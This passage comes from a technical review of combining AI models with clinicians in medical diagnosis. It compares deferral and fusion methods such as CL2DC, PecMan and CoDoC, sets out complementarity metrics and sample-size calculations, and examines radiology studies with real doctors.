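|---|---|---|
| Model, deferral and fusion | 93.57 | 85.27 |
| Model and fusion | 92.80 | 84.45 |
| Model and deferral | 92.37 | 84.05 |

The full system did best on both datasets. It gained about 0.8 points over the version without deferral and 1.2 over the version without fusion. The two reduced versions differ by about 0.4 points, or four images in a thousand, averaged over all coverage levels. The results are means of three training runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied, so a difference of 0.4 could easily be due to chance in training. A difference of 1.2 in the same direction on two datasets is more convincing, but still small.

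The averages also don't show that the better method at high coverage depended on the dataset. Deferral did better than fusion above 60% coverage on MiceBone, but fusion did better at high coverage on Galaxy Zoo. High coverage saves the most readings, so a hospital short of pathologists would care more about this part of the curve than about the average.

Too little training may explain why fusion does worse than deferral on MiceBone. The loss trains the fusion module only in proportion to the gate's probability for fusion. At 80% coverage, at most 20% of the total weight is left for fusion, or an average of 2.5% for each of the eight annotators. Deferral has no module to train. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that fusion may bring in a weak annotator, but deferral accepts such an annotator's label outright, which should be worse.

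Results on Galaxy Zoo can't show how much fusion adds, because the dataset's experts are simulated and the task appears from the published examples to have only two classes. In both published examples where CL2DC chose fusion, the final answer was the expert's label, which deferral would also have returned. The differences between versions on this dataset therefore reflect how easy each version is to train more than how much fusion adds.

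The experiment supports keeping both fusion and deferral as options when there is enough data to train them. It doesn't show that fusion is better than deferral, and it involved no clinicians at work. CL2DC also has two limits that matter in medicine. It uses only one expert per case, and it needs roughly balanced classes to avoid favouring the common ones, but classes in screening are very unbalanced.

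### PecMan: models for patient subgroups

A model can be accurate on average and still do worse for women than for men, or for younger patients than for older ones. These differences affect whom the system should consult. PecMan, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in April 2026 with the FairHAI benchmark, adds a separate model for each patient subgroup to the choice between AI and clinician.

The researchers first train a shared image network with a loss that gives more weight to difficult cases and to groups whose loss differs most from the loss across all patients. They then freeze this network and train one final layer per subgroup, such as one for men and one for women. Finally, they train a gating model and a fusion network, called the consolidator, on the outputs of all these models and a clinician's label. Group labels are needed only for training, because the gate works from the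 image alone.

The gate gives each participant a separate weight between 0 and 1. In use, the system rounds the weights, so only participants with a weight of 0.5 or above contribute to the diagnosis. For one skin lesion, the weights were 0.21 for the male model, 0.85 for the female model and 0.61 for the clinician. The consolidator combined the female model's "benign" with the clinician's "malignant" and correctly returned "benign".

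Separate weights make coverage harder to control. PecMan's constraint requires the models' weights to add up to at least the target on average, but the weights of two models can add up to well over 1 even when the clinician takes part in every case. In the four published examples at 50% coverage, the sums range from 1.06 to 1.55, and the clinician takes part in three. However, the plots show the clinicians' share following the budget, so the implementation may limit that share in some other way.

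FairHAI measures how well a system's scores rank cases, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It also uses an equity-scaled AUC, which is lower when AUC differs between groups. The table gives the area under the curve of each measure against coverage, in per cent.

| Dataset and groups | LECODU, AUC | PecMan, AUC | LECODU, equity-scaled | PecMan, equity-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, by sex | 94.60 | 97.63 | 94.44 | 97.21 |
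| CMMD mammograms, by age | 92.12 | 92.91 | 88.63 | 89.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, by race | 91.20 | 93.01 | 90.96 | 92.22 |

PecMan has higher equity-scaled scores than LECODU on all three datasets, but this is mostly because it performs better overall, and it isn't good evidence that PecMan treats groups more equally. The penalty for inequality between groups lowers LECODU's score by 0.16 points and PecMan's by 0.42 on HAM10000, and by 0.24 and 0.79 on the chest X-rays. PecMan loses less only on the mammograms, at 3.21 points against 3.49. The measure may also need checking, since the penalty raises an ordinary classifier's score from 91.21 to 91.56 on a fourth dataset, CheXpert.

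The comparison with LECODU is not entirely fair, because the researchers adapted it to this benchmark by having it use a randomly chosen subgroup model. All the clinicians are simulated, which favours fusion. Using AUC as the measure also favours it. A clinician with 98% sensitivity and specificity has an AUC of 98% from labels alone, because the labels can't rank one "malignant" case above another. Adding a model's probabilities ranks those cases and can raise the AUC without changing any diagnosis.

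It is also unclear how much the subgroup models contribute. At 50% coverage on HAM10000, about 70% of the cases sent to a model went to the one for the patient's own sex. The models also worked adequately on the other sex, so a mismatch did little harm. PecMan did better than a version with a single fair model, but that version also chose between the model and the clinician instead of fusing them, so the improvement could come from either change.

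Zhang and colleagues point out that each additional subgroup means another model to validate and maintain. They tested only two-way splits, such as patients up to 55 and over 55, and did not test combinations such as older women.

### A guide to choosing

| Situation | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians must read every case anyway | Fusion | There are no readings to save |
| There are two classes and one reader who gives only a label | Deferral | Fusion can rarely give more right answers |
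| Readers confuse particular classes, or can state their confidence | Fusion | A wrong or hesitant label still carries information |
| Readers are less accurate than the model | Fusion, or the model alone | Each deferral risks replacing a right answer |
| There are many readers with few recorded readings each | Deferral to a chosen reader | A fusion module would have too little data on each of them |
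| One party has to answer for each diagnosis | Deferral | The final answer is always the clinician's or the model's |
| Readings are scarce, and the model is reliable on cases it can recognise | A mixed system | The model takes the clear cases and fusion helps on the rest |

These conditions can conflict. A hospital whose diagnostic task has only two classes might still prefer fusion if it orders another test in doubtful cases, because it then needs an accurate probability as well as a correct diagnosis. A mixed system also needs more data than deferral. With a few hundred double-read cases, both the gate and the fusion module would be unreliable.

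Staffing can also limit the choice. Leitão and colleagues object that deferral picks the best decision-maker for each case separately and ignores how many cases the team can handle. On Chaoyang, such a gate would send nearly every case to the pathologist with 99% accuracy. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds workload limits and allows a heavier penalty for a missed disease than for a false alarm. A hospital with several readers would need both features, whether it deferred cases or fused predictions.

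Many hospitals could begin with a calibrated model and the multiplication rule, which need few clinician readings. A hospital can compare all three options using past cases that have a model output, an independent reading and a reference diagnosis, since deferral and fusion use the same clinician label. It can then estimate which kinds of cases the joint prediction improves on the model for, and request readings only for those. It should add plain deferral for a kind of case only if the clinician's label beats the joint prediction on cases not used to fit it.

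Confirming a small difference between the options takes a lot of data. Suppose that on 3% of cases one option is right and the other wrong. The hospital then needs about 600 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 percentage points, and about 15,000 for a difference of 0.4 points, like the one between fusion and deferral in the CL2DC experiment.

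## Measuring whether the combination helps

Whether a joint prediction looks helpful depends on what it is compared with. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, described in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call an improvement over the person alone "human augmentation". Complementarity, which they call synergy, also requires an improvement over the model alone.

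Augmentation is easy to achieve with a model that is more accurate than its users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that the earlier studies crediting explanations with better team performance all used a model that was more accurate than both the people alone and the team. The people in those studies would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the model's answer.

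### Choosing the baseline

Many papers compare the combination with the average reader, who is easier to beat than the better of the clinician and the model. The three Chaoyang pathologists average 92.7% accuracy, and one of them reaches 99%. A system with 95% accuracy would beat the average, but the hospital would make fewer errors if the pathologist with 99% accuracy read every slide. That pathologist may not have time, so a system that beats the average reader can still be useful.

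When a system combines a model's predictions with one reader's labels at a time, the clearest comparison is between that reader alone, the model alone and the two combined. A system that uses three readings per case should also beat a vote of the same three readers.

The model in the comparison also has to be good, because a joint prediction can beat a weak model much more easily than a strong one. On Chaoyang, the model alone is 72.65% accurate in the CL2DC preprint by Zhang and colleagues, 82.4% in the work on LECOMH and LECODU, and 96.0% in a breakdown of L2CU's results. These papers train their models and divide the patches differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

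Published systems support claims of different strength:

| Work | What the combination beat | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kerrigan and colleagues, multiplication rule | The average participant and the classifier | Everyday photographs |
| LECOMH with one reader, chest X-rays | The average reader and the model | The best reader was probably more accurate |
| Hemmer and colleagues, pairs of radiologists | The better radiologist and the classifier, by 0.1 to 1.5 points | Deferral, not fusion |
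| L2CU | Each admitted reader, and the model on CIFAR-10H | Simulated readers |
| CL2DC | Rival systems at the same coverage | The main results compare systems with one another |

The evidence for L2CU on CIFAR-10H comes from the same breakdown. The readers are right on 94.0% of the photographs, the model on 97.1% and the joint prediction on 99.3%. The figures for the readers and the joint prediction agree with the accuracies that Pitawela and colleagues report elsewhere.

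### A worked example from Chaoyang

The breakdown records who was right in each decision. These are the shares for Chaoyang:

| Reader | Model | Joint prediction | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 92.16% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3.35% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1.82% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.13% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0.00% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0.49% |
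| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1.29% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.76% |

Adding the rows in which each is right gives an accuracy of 95.27% for the reader, 96.00% for the model and 97.46% for the joint prediction. The joint prediction therefore gains 1.46 percentage points over the model, which is more accurate than the reader. At least one of the reader and the model is right in 99.11% of decisions, so a perfect choice between them would have gained 3.11 points. The joint prediction achieved 47% of that gain.

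These sums don't match the accuracies that Pitawela and colleagues report for the same dataset, 85.8% for the readers and 98.8% for the joint prediction. Both figures exclude the pathologist with 99.6% accuracy, whom L2CU filtered out, but including that pathologist would raise the readers' average only to 90.4%. The breakdown therefore illustrates the arithmetic but shouldn't be used to judge L2CU.

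### Formal definitions

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, define both the gain and the room for it. Let $L_H$, $L_M$ and $L_J$ be the average losses of the human, the model and the joint decision. With plain accuracy, these are error rates. The complementarity potential is the loss of the better party, and the complementarity effect is the part of it that the combination removes:

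$$CP=\min(L_H,L_M),\qquad CE=\min(L_H,L_M)-L_J$$

They divide the potential into an inherent part, the errors that the other party could correct, and a collaborative part, the errors that neither could correct alone. In their example of 25 cases, the AI makes 13 errors and the human makes 15, and both are wrong on five cases. The potential is the AI's 13 errors, because the AI is the more accurate of the two. Eight of these are inherent and five are collaborative. If the team makes nine errors, the effect is four, because the team makes four fewer errors than the AI alone.

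On the Chaoyang figures, the potential is 4.00 points, of which 3.11 are inherent and 0.89 collaborative. The joint prediction gains 1.82 points by using readers' correct labels where the model is wrong, and another 0.13 where both are wrong. It loses 0.49 points by replacing correct model answers. Hemmer and colleagues count that loss in the collaborative part, which makes the collaborative effect −0.36 points. The joint prediction therefore helps here by choosing well between the reader's and the model's answers, since occasionally recovering an answer neither gave doesn't make up for the correct model answers it replaces.

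In the tree-based account of June 2026, Ferrario compares this definition with a stricter one. If $\ell_{H,i}$ and $\ell_{M,i}$ are the losses on case $i$, the stricter measure is

$$\Psi=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(\ell_{H,i},\ell_{M,i})-L_J$$

Taking the minimum separately for each case makes the baseline an oracle that always picks the better prediction. $\Psi$ cannot exceed $CE$, and the two are equal only if one party is at least as good as the other on every case. Suppose the human has a loss of 0 on one case and 4 on another, while the model has 4 and 0. Joint predictions with a loss of 1 on each case have half the average loss of either party, but on each case one party alone had a loss of 0. On the Chaoyang figures, $CE$ is 1.46 points and $\Psi$ is −1.65.

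Ferrario argues that the stricter baseline suits medicine and other settings where individual errors matter. The ordinary baseline is more practical for deciding whether to use a system, because a hospital can rely on the better of the clinician and the AI but not on an oracle.

Ferrario also proves that, with two classes, a rule whose combined probability always lies between its two inputs can't beat the oracle under any loss that falls as the probability on the true class rises. If the clinician gives a 70% chance of disease and the model 90%, an average of 80% is worse than the model's figure when the disease is present and worse than the clinician's when it is absent. This limit doesn't apply to the multiplication rule, because its result can fall outside that range. For example, starting from even odds, two independent estimates of 80% combine to 94%.

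Campagner and colleagues express complementarity in terms of disagreements between the human and the model. Suppose there are two classes and the final answer is always the shared one when both parties agree. The combination is then complementary exactly when each party is right in more than half of the disagreements settled in its favour. If the model is more accurate than the human, only the disagreements settled in the human's favour need checking, because if the human meets this condition, the model does too.

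### Labels corrected and labels spoiled

Pitawela and colleagues call the share of a reader's wrong labels that the system corrects the positive alteration rate, and the share of right labels that it makes wrong the negative alteration rate. For $R$ readers,

$$A_+=\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{\text{wrong labels corrected}_j}{\text{wrong labels}_j},\qquad A_-=\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{\text{right labels spoiled}_j}{\text{right labels}_j}$$

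In the Chaoyang breakdown, the readers are wrong in 4.73% of all decisions and the system corrects them in 3.48% of all decisions, so the pooled positive rate (the share of wrong decisions corrected) is 73.6%. The readers are right in 95.27% of all decisions and the system makes 1.29% of all decisions wrong that the readers had right, so the negative rate (the share of right decisions made wrong) is 1.4%. Both rates are well below the published 96.8% and 4.5%.

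A small negative rate can outweigh a large positive one because the two rates have very different denominators. With the rates from the breakdown, a system would help readers who are less than about 98.2% accurate and harm more accurate ones. For a reader who is 99% accurate, it would correct 0.7% of all labels and spoil 1.3%.

Alteration rates also omit a comparison with the model alone. If the system ignored the reader and always used the model's answer, it would correct 81.2% of the wrong labels, more than the joint prediction does. But it would also change 3.3% of the right labels to wrong ones, which is why it is less accurate overall.

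### Accuracy at each level of coverage

An accuracy-coverage curve plots a system's accuracy at each level of coverage, and the area under it is the average accuracy across all levels. For instance, if accuracy is 94%, 95%, 95%, 93%, 89% and 83% as coverage rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and straight lines join the points, the area is 92.1%.

The curve has to include the cases that people decide. Older curves for classifiers that may abstain count only the cases the classifier decides. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, point out that by this measure a classifier appears to do best by always abstaining. Their joint curves count all errors made by the classifier and by people.

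They also describe a useful baseline for deferral. If the system picks cases for the human at random, the curve is a straight line from the human's accuracy to the model's. Using the accuracies in the CL2DC preprint, one can calculate the area for a system that sends random cases to the best reader:

| Task | Random cases to the best reader | CL2DC |
|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang, three readers | 85.8 | 88.9 |
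| NIH, airspace opacity | 89.7 | 91.5 |
| MiceBone | 82.1 | 85.3 |

CL2DC does better by about 2 to 3 points. The reader accuracies are rounded, so these differences are approximate. LECODU's area of 85.7 on Chaoyang is no better than this simple baseline, but LECODU chooses readers at random, so it can't make full use of the best reader.

An area computed over the full range of coverage gives levels that a hospital would never use the same weight as those it would. Konuk and colleagues therefore suggest partial areas, such as the area between 90% and 100% coverage for a hospital with few doctors available. Dividing a partial area by the width of its coverage range gives the average over that range.

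One study tested deferral on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with tissue diagnoses as the reference and assessments from about 14 doctors per examination. Its main measure was F1, which combines the share of positive diagnoses that are correct with the share of diseased patients found. On images from scanner types absent from training, deferral raised F1 by about 4% compared with either the doctors or the model alone, and took 75% less of the doctors' time. The best coverage varied widely. On hospitals and scanners included in training, it was 95% for a model with temperature scaling and 60% for one of the ensembles. A hospital should choose the coverage using cases separate from the test set, because the highest point on a test curve is partly due to luck.

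In the published version of the CL2DC paper, Zhang and colleagues object to how researchers usually draw these curves. The usual method runs the gating model on every test case, sorts the cases by deferral score, and sends the highest-scoring ones to a human until coverage reaches the target. A clinic can't do this because it has to decide about each patient before seeing the next.

A threshold set on past cases would solve that problem, though coverage would only approximately meet the target. The curve would still depend on the coverage used in training, which is the second problem. Zhang and colleagues trained CL2DC on Chaoyang with coverage targets of 20% and 60%, then drew a full curve for each by sorting, and the curves differed considerably. Researchers who report only the better curve will make their method look too good.

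They address this by using the coverage penalty to train a separate system for each coverage target, and they did so for every method at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Each point on the curve then represents a system that can decide case by case. This takes five times as much training, and the curve no longer describes a single system, so a hospital should look at the point it would use.

Systems with the same coverage can require different amounts of clinician work. At 50% coverage, a system that sends each remaining case to one reader uses an average of 0.5 readings per case across all cases, while one that sends it to three uses 1.5. Results should include the number of readings. They should also include the accuracy of the clinician working alone, because a mixed system may still combine predictions at 0% coverage, so its accuracy there may differ from the clinician's.

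### Missed disease and false alarms

Accuracy weights sensitivity by the share of patients with the disease and specificity by the share without it. On a balanced test set, such as the NIH one for airspace opacity, the two count about equally. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, specificity counts nine times as much as sensitivity. This difference can reverse a result, as it did in the screening example.

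Costs can change the result too. If a missed disease is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm and the prevalence is $\pi$, the expected cost per patient is

$$c\,\pi\,(1-\text{sensitivity})+(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The clinician has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the model has 95% and 80%, and the joint prediction has 90% and 92%.

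| | Missed | False alarms | Cost if $c=1$ | Cost if $c=10$ | Cost if $c=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 20 | 45 | 65 | 245 | 645 |
| Model | 5 | 180 | 185 | 230 | 330 |
| Joint prediction | 10 | 72 | 82 | 172 | 372 |

The joint prediction is complementary only if a missed disease is between 2.7 and 21.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the clinician alone is better, and above it the model alone is. For a fair comparison, the model and the joint prediction should each use the probability threshold that suits the chosen costs. Using F1 is also a choice of costs, since it counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally.

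### How many cases a small gain needs

The joint prediction and its baseline are answers to the same cases, so the statistical test should be paired. McNemar's test uses only the cases where one is right and the other wrong. If the joint prediction is the only one right in $b$ cases and the only one wrong in $c$, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. To show complementarity, the joint prediction must pass this test against both the clinician and the model. Because both tests must be significant, neither needs a stricter threshold.

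Suppose the joint prediction corrects the model in 2.0% of cases and spoils its answer in 0.5%, rates close to those in the Chaoyang breakdown. The gain $d$ is 0.015, and the share of cases $s$ where only one of them is right is 0.025. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the number of cases needed is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{s}+0.84\sqrt{s-d^2}}{d}\right)^2=\left(\frac{0.310+0.132}{0.015}\right)^2\approx 870$$

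If the model and the joint prediction differ on 10% of cases instead, detecting the same gain takes about 3,500 cases. Testing them on separate groups of patients would take about 2,200 patients per group, assuming accuracies of 96.0% for the model and 97.5% for the joint prediction.

Sensitivity is measured only in patients with the disease. To detect a gain of 1.5 points at the same rates of disagreement, a study would need 870 of these patients. At a prevalence of 1%, it would have to include about 87,000 people to find that many.

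### Variation between readers and patients

The calculation assumes independent cases, but medical studies often include many readings of the same case. Campagner and colleagues reanalyse one study in which medical professionals assessed 30 cases for ulcerative colitis, first alone and then with output from a simulated AI. The professionals made the final decisions themselves, but the same statistics apply to fusion. Their accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.2%, while the AI alone reached 80.0%. Of 4,336 answers, 226 changed from wrong to right and 156 from right to wrong. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 12.8. If all the answers were independent, a statistic at least that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

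But there were only 30 cases, with about 145 answers each. If the changes that different readers make on the same case have a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of the average gain is about eight times what it would be if those changes were independent. A gain of this size would then arise by chance about one time in five. Adding readers would not fully make up for having so few cases.

A bootstrap can account for both sources of variation. It randomly draws cases and readers from the study, each with replacement, and recalculates the joint prediction's gain over the clinician and over the model. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each gain. If one patient contributes several images, the bootstrap should draw patients instead of images. With only three readers, as on Chaoyang, it provides little information about how the system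 would work with other pathologists.

Training also adds variation to the measured accuracy. Pitawela and colleagues report 99.1% accuracy on Chaoyang for L2CU and 99.0% for LECODU, but L2CU's standard deviation is 0.4 points, so the 0.1-point difference is not evidence that L2CU is better.

Averages can also hide readers who do worse with the system. When L2CU ran without profiles on CIFAR-10N, average accuracy rose by about 8 points, but 11 of the 80 readers didn't improve. A hospital should check each reader's results before asking all of them to use the system.

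The same applies to groups of patients. Suppose a clinician is 95% accurate for men and 85% for women, while a model is 85% accurate for men and 95% for women. With equal numbers of men and women, each is 90% accurate overall. A joint prediction with 93% accuracy in both groups is complementary overall, but it does worse than the clinician for men and worse than the model for women. Using the clinician for men and the model for women would give 95%. Detecting this requires enough patients in every group. If a group makes up 10% of patients, a study that needs 870 cases from it must include about 8,700 patients in total.

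## Results with real clinicians

Many of the tests described so far used photographs or simulated readers. Fewer studies use doctors' own judgements, mostly about real patients. Their results depend heavily on whether a formula combines those judgements with the AI's output, a rule picks one of the two, or the doctor decides after seeing the AI's answer.

### A formula applied to recorded readings

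Under the simplest formula, the diagnosis is disease if either the doctor or the AI reports it. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) provides the counts needed to test this formula on brain haemorrhage, which is bleeding inside the skull. Three commercial AI services ran alongside the radiologists of 67 Moscow hospitals, and two experts checked 3,409 of the CT scans. The last column below is calculated from the published totals.

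| Radiologist reports haemorrhage | AI reports haemorrhage | Scans | Scans with a haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,044 | 1,044 |
| Yes | No | 49 | 45 |
| No | Yes | 305 | 12 |
| No | No | 2,011 | 0 |

The AI found all 12 haemorrhages that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found all 45 that the AI missed. Khoruzhaya and colleagues call this complete complementarity, but misses were so rare that, if the AI and the radiologists erred independently, we would expect only about half a shared miss, and none about 60% of the time. The two experts could also see the radiologist's report and the AI's result, so they had no prompt to look for a haemorrhage that the radiologist and the AI had both missed.

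The "either" rule would find all 1,101 haemorrhages, 12 more than the radiologists, but it would raise 297 false alarms instead of 4. That is about 24 extra false alarms for each extra haemorrhage found. The rule keeps every false alarm the AI raises, and the AI's false-positive rate was 12.65%, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. Accuracy would fall from 99.5% to 91.3%.

The most accurate rule based on these two yes-or-no answers is to copy the radiologist every time. When only the radiologist reported a haemorrhage, the radiologist was right in 45 of 49 scans. When only the AI did, it was right in 12 of 305. The AI's answer is still useful for deciding which scans to check again. A second look at the 305 scans that only the AI flagged, 9% of the total, would have found all 12 haemorrhages that the radiologists missed, because none of the 2,011 scans that both had cleared contained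 one.

The radiologists could see the AI's output while they wrote their reports, so the study can't show how accurate they would have been alone. Access to the output did not stop them from leaving out 12 haemorrhages, all of which the AI had flagged.

The AI missed fewer hip fractures than the radiologists did in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* (Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues, 2026), which studied breaks near the top of the thigh bone that are easy to overlook because the pieces have not moved. The radiologists' routine reports missed 15 of 197 fractures and called 22 doubtful, while the AI missed two and called six doubtful. The "either" rule also missed two, but the radiologists settled the AI's six doubtful cases, which raised the number of definite detections from 189 to 195.

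The "either" rule produced only one false alarm on the 197 X-rays without a fracture, which came from the AI and not the radiologists. However, half of the X-rays in this retrospective study showed a fracture, so the balance of benefits and false alarms would differ in an emergency department where fractures are rarer. The rule worked well with this AI but badly with the Moscow services, which is a good reason to fit the rule to data.

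In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression that combined an AI's predictions with those of 227 professional radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 or 60 chest X-rays, from a pool of 324 patients, and gave a probability for each finding. The regression used the probabilities that radiologists gave after seeing the patient's clinical history but not the AI's output. The AI was a 2019 algorithm that used only the image. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital.

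The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, and the combination had an AUC of 0.88. By this measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and the combination was more accurate than 86%. The regression had two advantages over the "either" rule. It used probabilities instead of labels, and the radiologists had information that the AI did not. Agarwal and colleagues computed the 0.88 on the same cases they used to fit the regression, but a regression with so few coefficients should overfit only slightly. The result doesn't show whether the most accurate radiologists would gain, because the regression used one formula for radiologists of all abilities.

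Fusion can also work outside imaging. Zöller and colleagues (2025) pooled the lists of possible diagnoses that physicians and language models gave for written case descriptions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises the study, which covered over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 cases. Mixed groups did better than physicians or models alone, because people and models made different errors that cancelled out. Adding just one model to a group of physicians clearly improved the results. A written case is easier to diagnose than a patient, though, because somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. Language models have also improved a lot since the study, so physicians may now add less.

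None of these studies is a prospective trial of a learned fusion system. The Moscow hospitals collected their scans prospectively, but the results of the "either" rule were calculated afterwards, and no patient's treatment depended on them.

### Deferral tested on recorded readings

Larger tests of deferral have mostly been in screening, where radiologists could be spared from reading many normal images. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested a system with two thresholds. The system calls a mammogram normal if the AI's score is below the lower threshold and suspicious if it is above the upper one. The radiologist decides the rest. The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data.

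*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, which learns where to put such thresholds. It uses past cases to estimate how the AI and the clinicians perform at each value of the AI's confidence score, and it defers to the clinicians in the ranges where they do better. It smooths these estimates, which helps when a site has few cancers to learn from. Because CoDoC needs only the AI's score, it can work with a commercial model that only its vendor may change.

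The table gives sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent:

| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | With deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| German mammograms, one reader | 87.2 / 93.4 | 84.6 / 91.3 | 89.8 / 94.3 |
| UK mammograms, two readers and arbitration | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, the AI with the largest gain | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |

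In the German test, the AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, yet deferral improved both because the AI was very accurate when it was confident. It correctly cleared 63% of all examinations without a radiologist.

That result comes from a simulation in which the radiologist accepts all of the AI's confident decisions, including the wrong ones. In the product that Leibig and colleagues have in mind, the software only fills in a normal report or shows a warning, and the radiologist makes the final decision. A real radiologist would correct some of the AI's mistakes and reject some of its correct warnings, so the actual result could be better or worse. The test also includes only cancers that screening had detected, so it can't show what happens to cancers that both original readers missed.

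The UK sensitivities are lower because that test is stricter, counting every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. CoDoC did slightly better than two readers with arbitration while cutting readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. With another setting, it raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues count that specificity as no worse than the clinicians' because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. That margin is generous for screening, where a one-point drop means ten more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The US gain is larger, but the sensitivity there is based on only about 30 cancers.

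For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial AI systems on X-rays from Bangladesh. Deferral improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of them but did not improve it for the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists. To see whether a better rule could have helped, they fitted one to the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten ranges of the AI score. Even with this advantage, the rule hardly improved on the two best systems. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it pays for a deferral system.

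Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, extended CoDoC to five stages of liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Across three test sets, the system used the model's prediction for 73.7% to 92.0% of cases and deferred the rest to radiologists. On the largest set, of 192 patients, the main measure, an AUC adapted to ordered stages, was 0.92 with deferral, 0.90 for the model alone and 0.91 for the radiologists alone. These gains were too small to distinguish from chance in samples of this size, so the main benefit is less work for radiologists. That saving may be smaller than it looks, because a radiologist would still have to read many of these scans for other reasons, such as finding tumours.

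The plain deferral system that Sun and colleagues tested was no more accurate than its AI on the radiologists' recorded readings. They also tested deferral with guidance, in which the system can let the AI decide, send the case to a radiologist, or send it to a radiologist along with the AI's output. Their main dataset comes from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which recorded readings both with and without AI help, so they did not have to guess how radiologists respond to advice.

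The AI alone, the radiologists alone and the radiologists with AI help were each right on about 92% of the findings. Deferral with guidance was right on 97.5% and sent 38% of the decisions to a radiologist. This gain is very large, but there are reasons to be cautious about it.

A version given only the name of the finding, without the image, also reached 97.5%. It effectively used the best option for each of the 14 findings, so it didn't pick out the difficult X-rays. Choosing by finding should have helped plain deferral too. The AI and the radiologists were about equally accurate overall, but each was better on some findings, so assigning each finding to the better of the two would beat both. But plain deferral stayed at 92.0%, which suggests that its training went wrong. The 5.5-point gap may therefore exaggerate what guidance adds.

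Sun and colleagues also merged readings from different radiologists into one "meta-expert", because no single radiologist had read all the X-rays. A hospital, however, would send the case to whichever radiologist is on duty. They repeated the test on two larger sets of X-rays, where guidance raised accuracy from 95.0% to 98.8% and from 95.3% to 96.9%, but they had to simulate both the AI and the readings that radiologists would make with its help.

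### When the doctor combines the two

In most hospitals that use AI, the radiologist sees the AI's output and takes it into account, rather than applying a formula. Agarwal and colleagues tested how well this works by having the same radiologists read X-rays with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget what they had seen.

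When the radiologists saw the AI's output, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But on average their probabilities came no closer to the reference diagnosis, although a formula using the same information could have improved on both the radiologists and the AI. By contrast, the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's output helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were rightly confident that nothing was there. About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI help, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would.

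To find out what goes wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple model of how people update their beliefs. Let $O_H$ be the odds of disease according to the radiologist's own reading, and let $\Lambda$ be how many times as likely the AI's output is with the disease as without it. The odds that the radiologist reports after seeing the AI are then

$$O=\Lambda^{\,b}\,O_H^{\,d}$$

A perfect reasoner has $b=d=1$ and calculates $\Lambda$ among patients for whom their own reading would have been the same, to avoid counting shared evidence twice. The best fit to the radiologists was $b=0.26$ and $d=0.88$, with a $\Lambda$ that ignored their own reading. They gave the AI too little weight and wrongly treated its output as independent of what they had already seen in the same X-ray.

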